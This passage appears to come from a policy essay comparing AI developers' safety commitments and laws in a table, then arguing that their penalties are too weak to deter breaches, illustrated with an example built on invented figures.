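| Commitment | Who is bound? | What triggers it? | What must they do? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Anthropic | A highly capable model, and either a clear lead or careful rivals | Delay until it has contained the risk, matched its rivals' safeguards or lost its lead | Mostly Anthropic, with outside review in some cases | Nothing stated |
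| OpenAI's Critical threshold | OpenAI | A model reaches the threshold | Have sufficient safeguards during development | OpenAI's staff and a committee of its board | Nothing stated |
| The Paris Call's promise on shutdown | Nine companies | Signing | Have ways to shut down models, even in training | National authorities in general, but none by name | Nothing stated |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Developing a frontier model | Publish and follow a framework, and report incidents | California's emergency office and attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
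| The EU code and the AI Act | Signatories, with the Act binding other providers too | A model powerful enough to pose risks to society as a whole | Assess and reduce the risks, and hold back a model if they are unacceptable | The European Commission | Loss of market access, or a fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties, listed in the last column, are the weakest part of these commitments. Three of the five have no stated penalty, and California's $1 million fine is tiny for companies of this size, at about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised in its share offering. The European penalties are much larger, but the Commission has been able to impose them on these companies only since August 2026, so nobody knows how readily it will do so.

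The voluntary promises lack penalties because a company that writes its own promise gains the goodwill without them, and because a penalty needs someone with the right to collect it. The Windfall Clause would give a beneficiary that right through a contract enforceable in court. A developer could similarly agree to pay a public body a fixed sum whenever an independent evaluator found a breach of its safety promise, but none of the frameworks contains such a clause.

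An example with invented figures shows how large a penalty must be to deter a company. Suppose a company with a turnover of €50 billion can earn an extra €500 million by skipping a month of tests, and has a 50% chance of being caught. A $1 million fine would make almost no difference. A fine of 3% of turnover would be €1.5 billion, so the expected fine would be €750 million, more than the company would gain. But if the chance of being caught were only 20%, the expected fine would fall to €300 million and breaking the rule would be profitable. Evaluators with good access and employees who feel free to talk to them raise that chance, so the last two columns depend on each other.

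Fines also fail to deter a company that expects the first superintelligence to be worth more than any sum a court could demand. A regulator that can halt a training run can deter such a company more effectively, because the company would lose the time it hoped to gain. As of December 2026, the clearest example of this power was the American government's use of export controls against Anthropic, although the government did not base them on any published safety standard.
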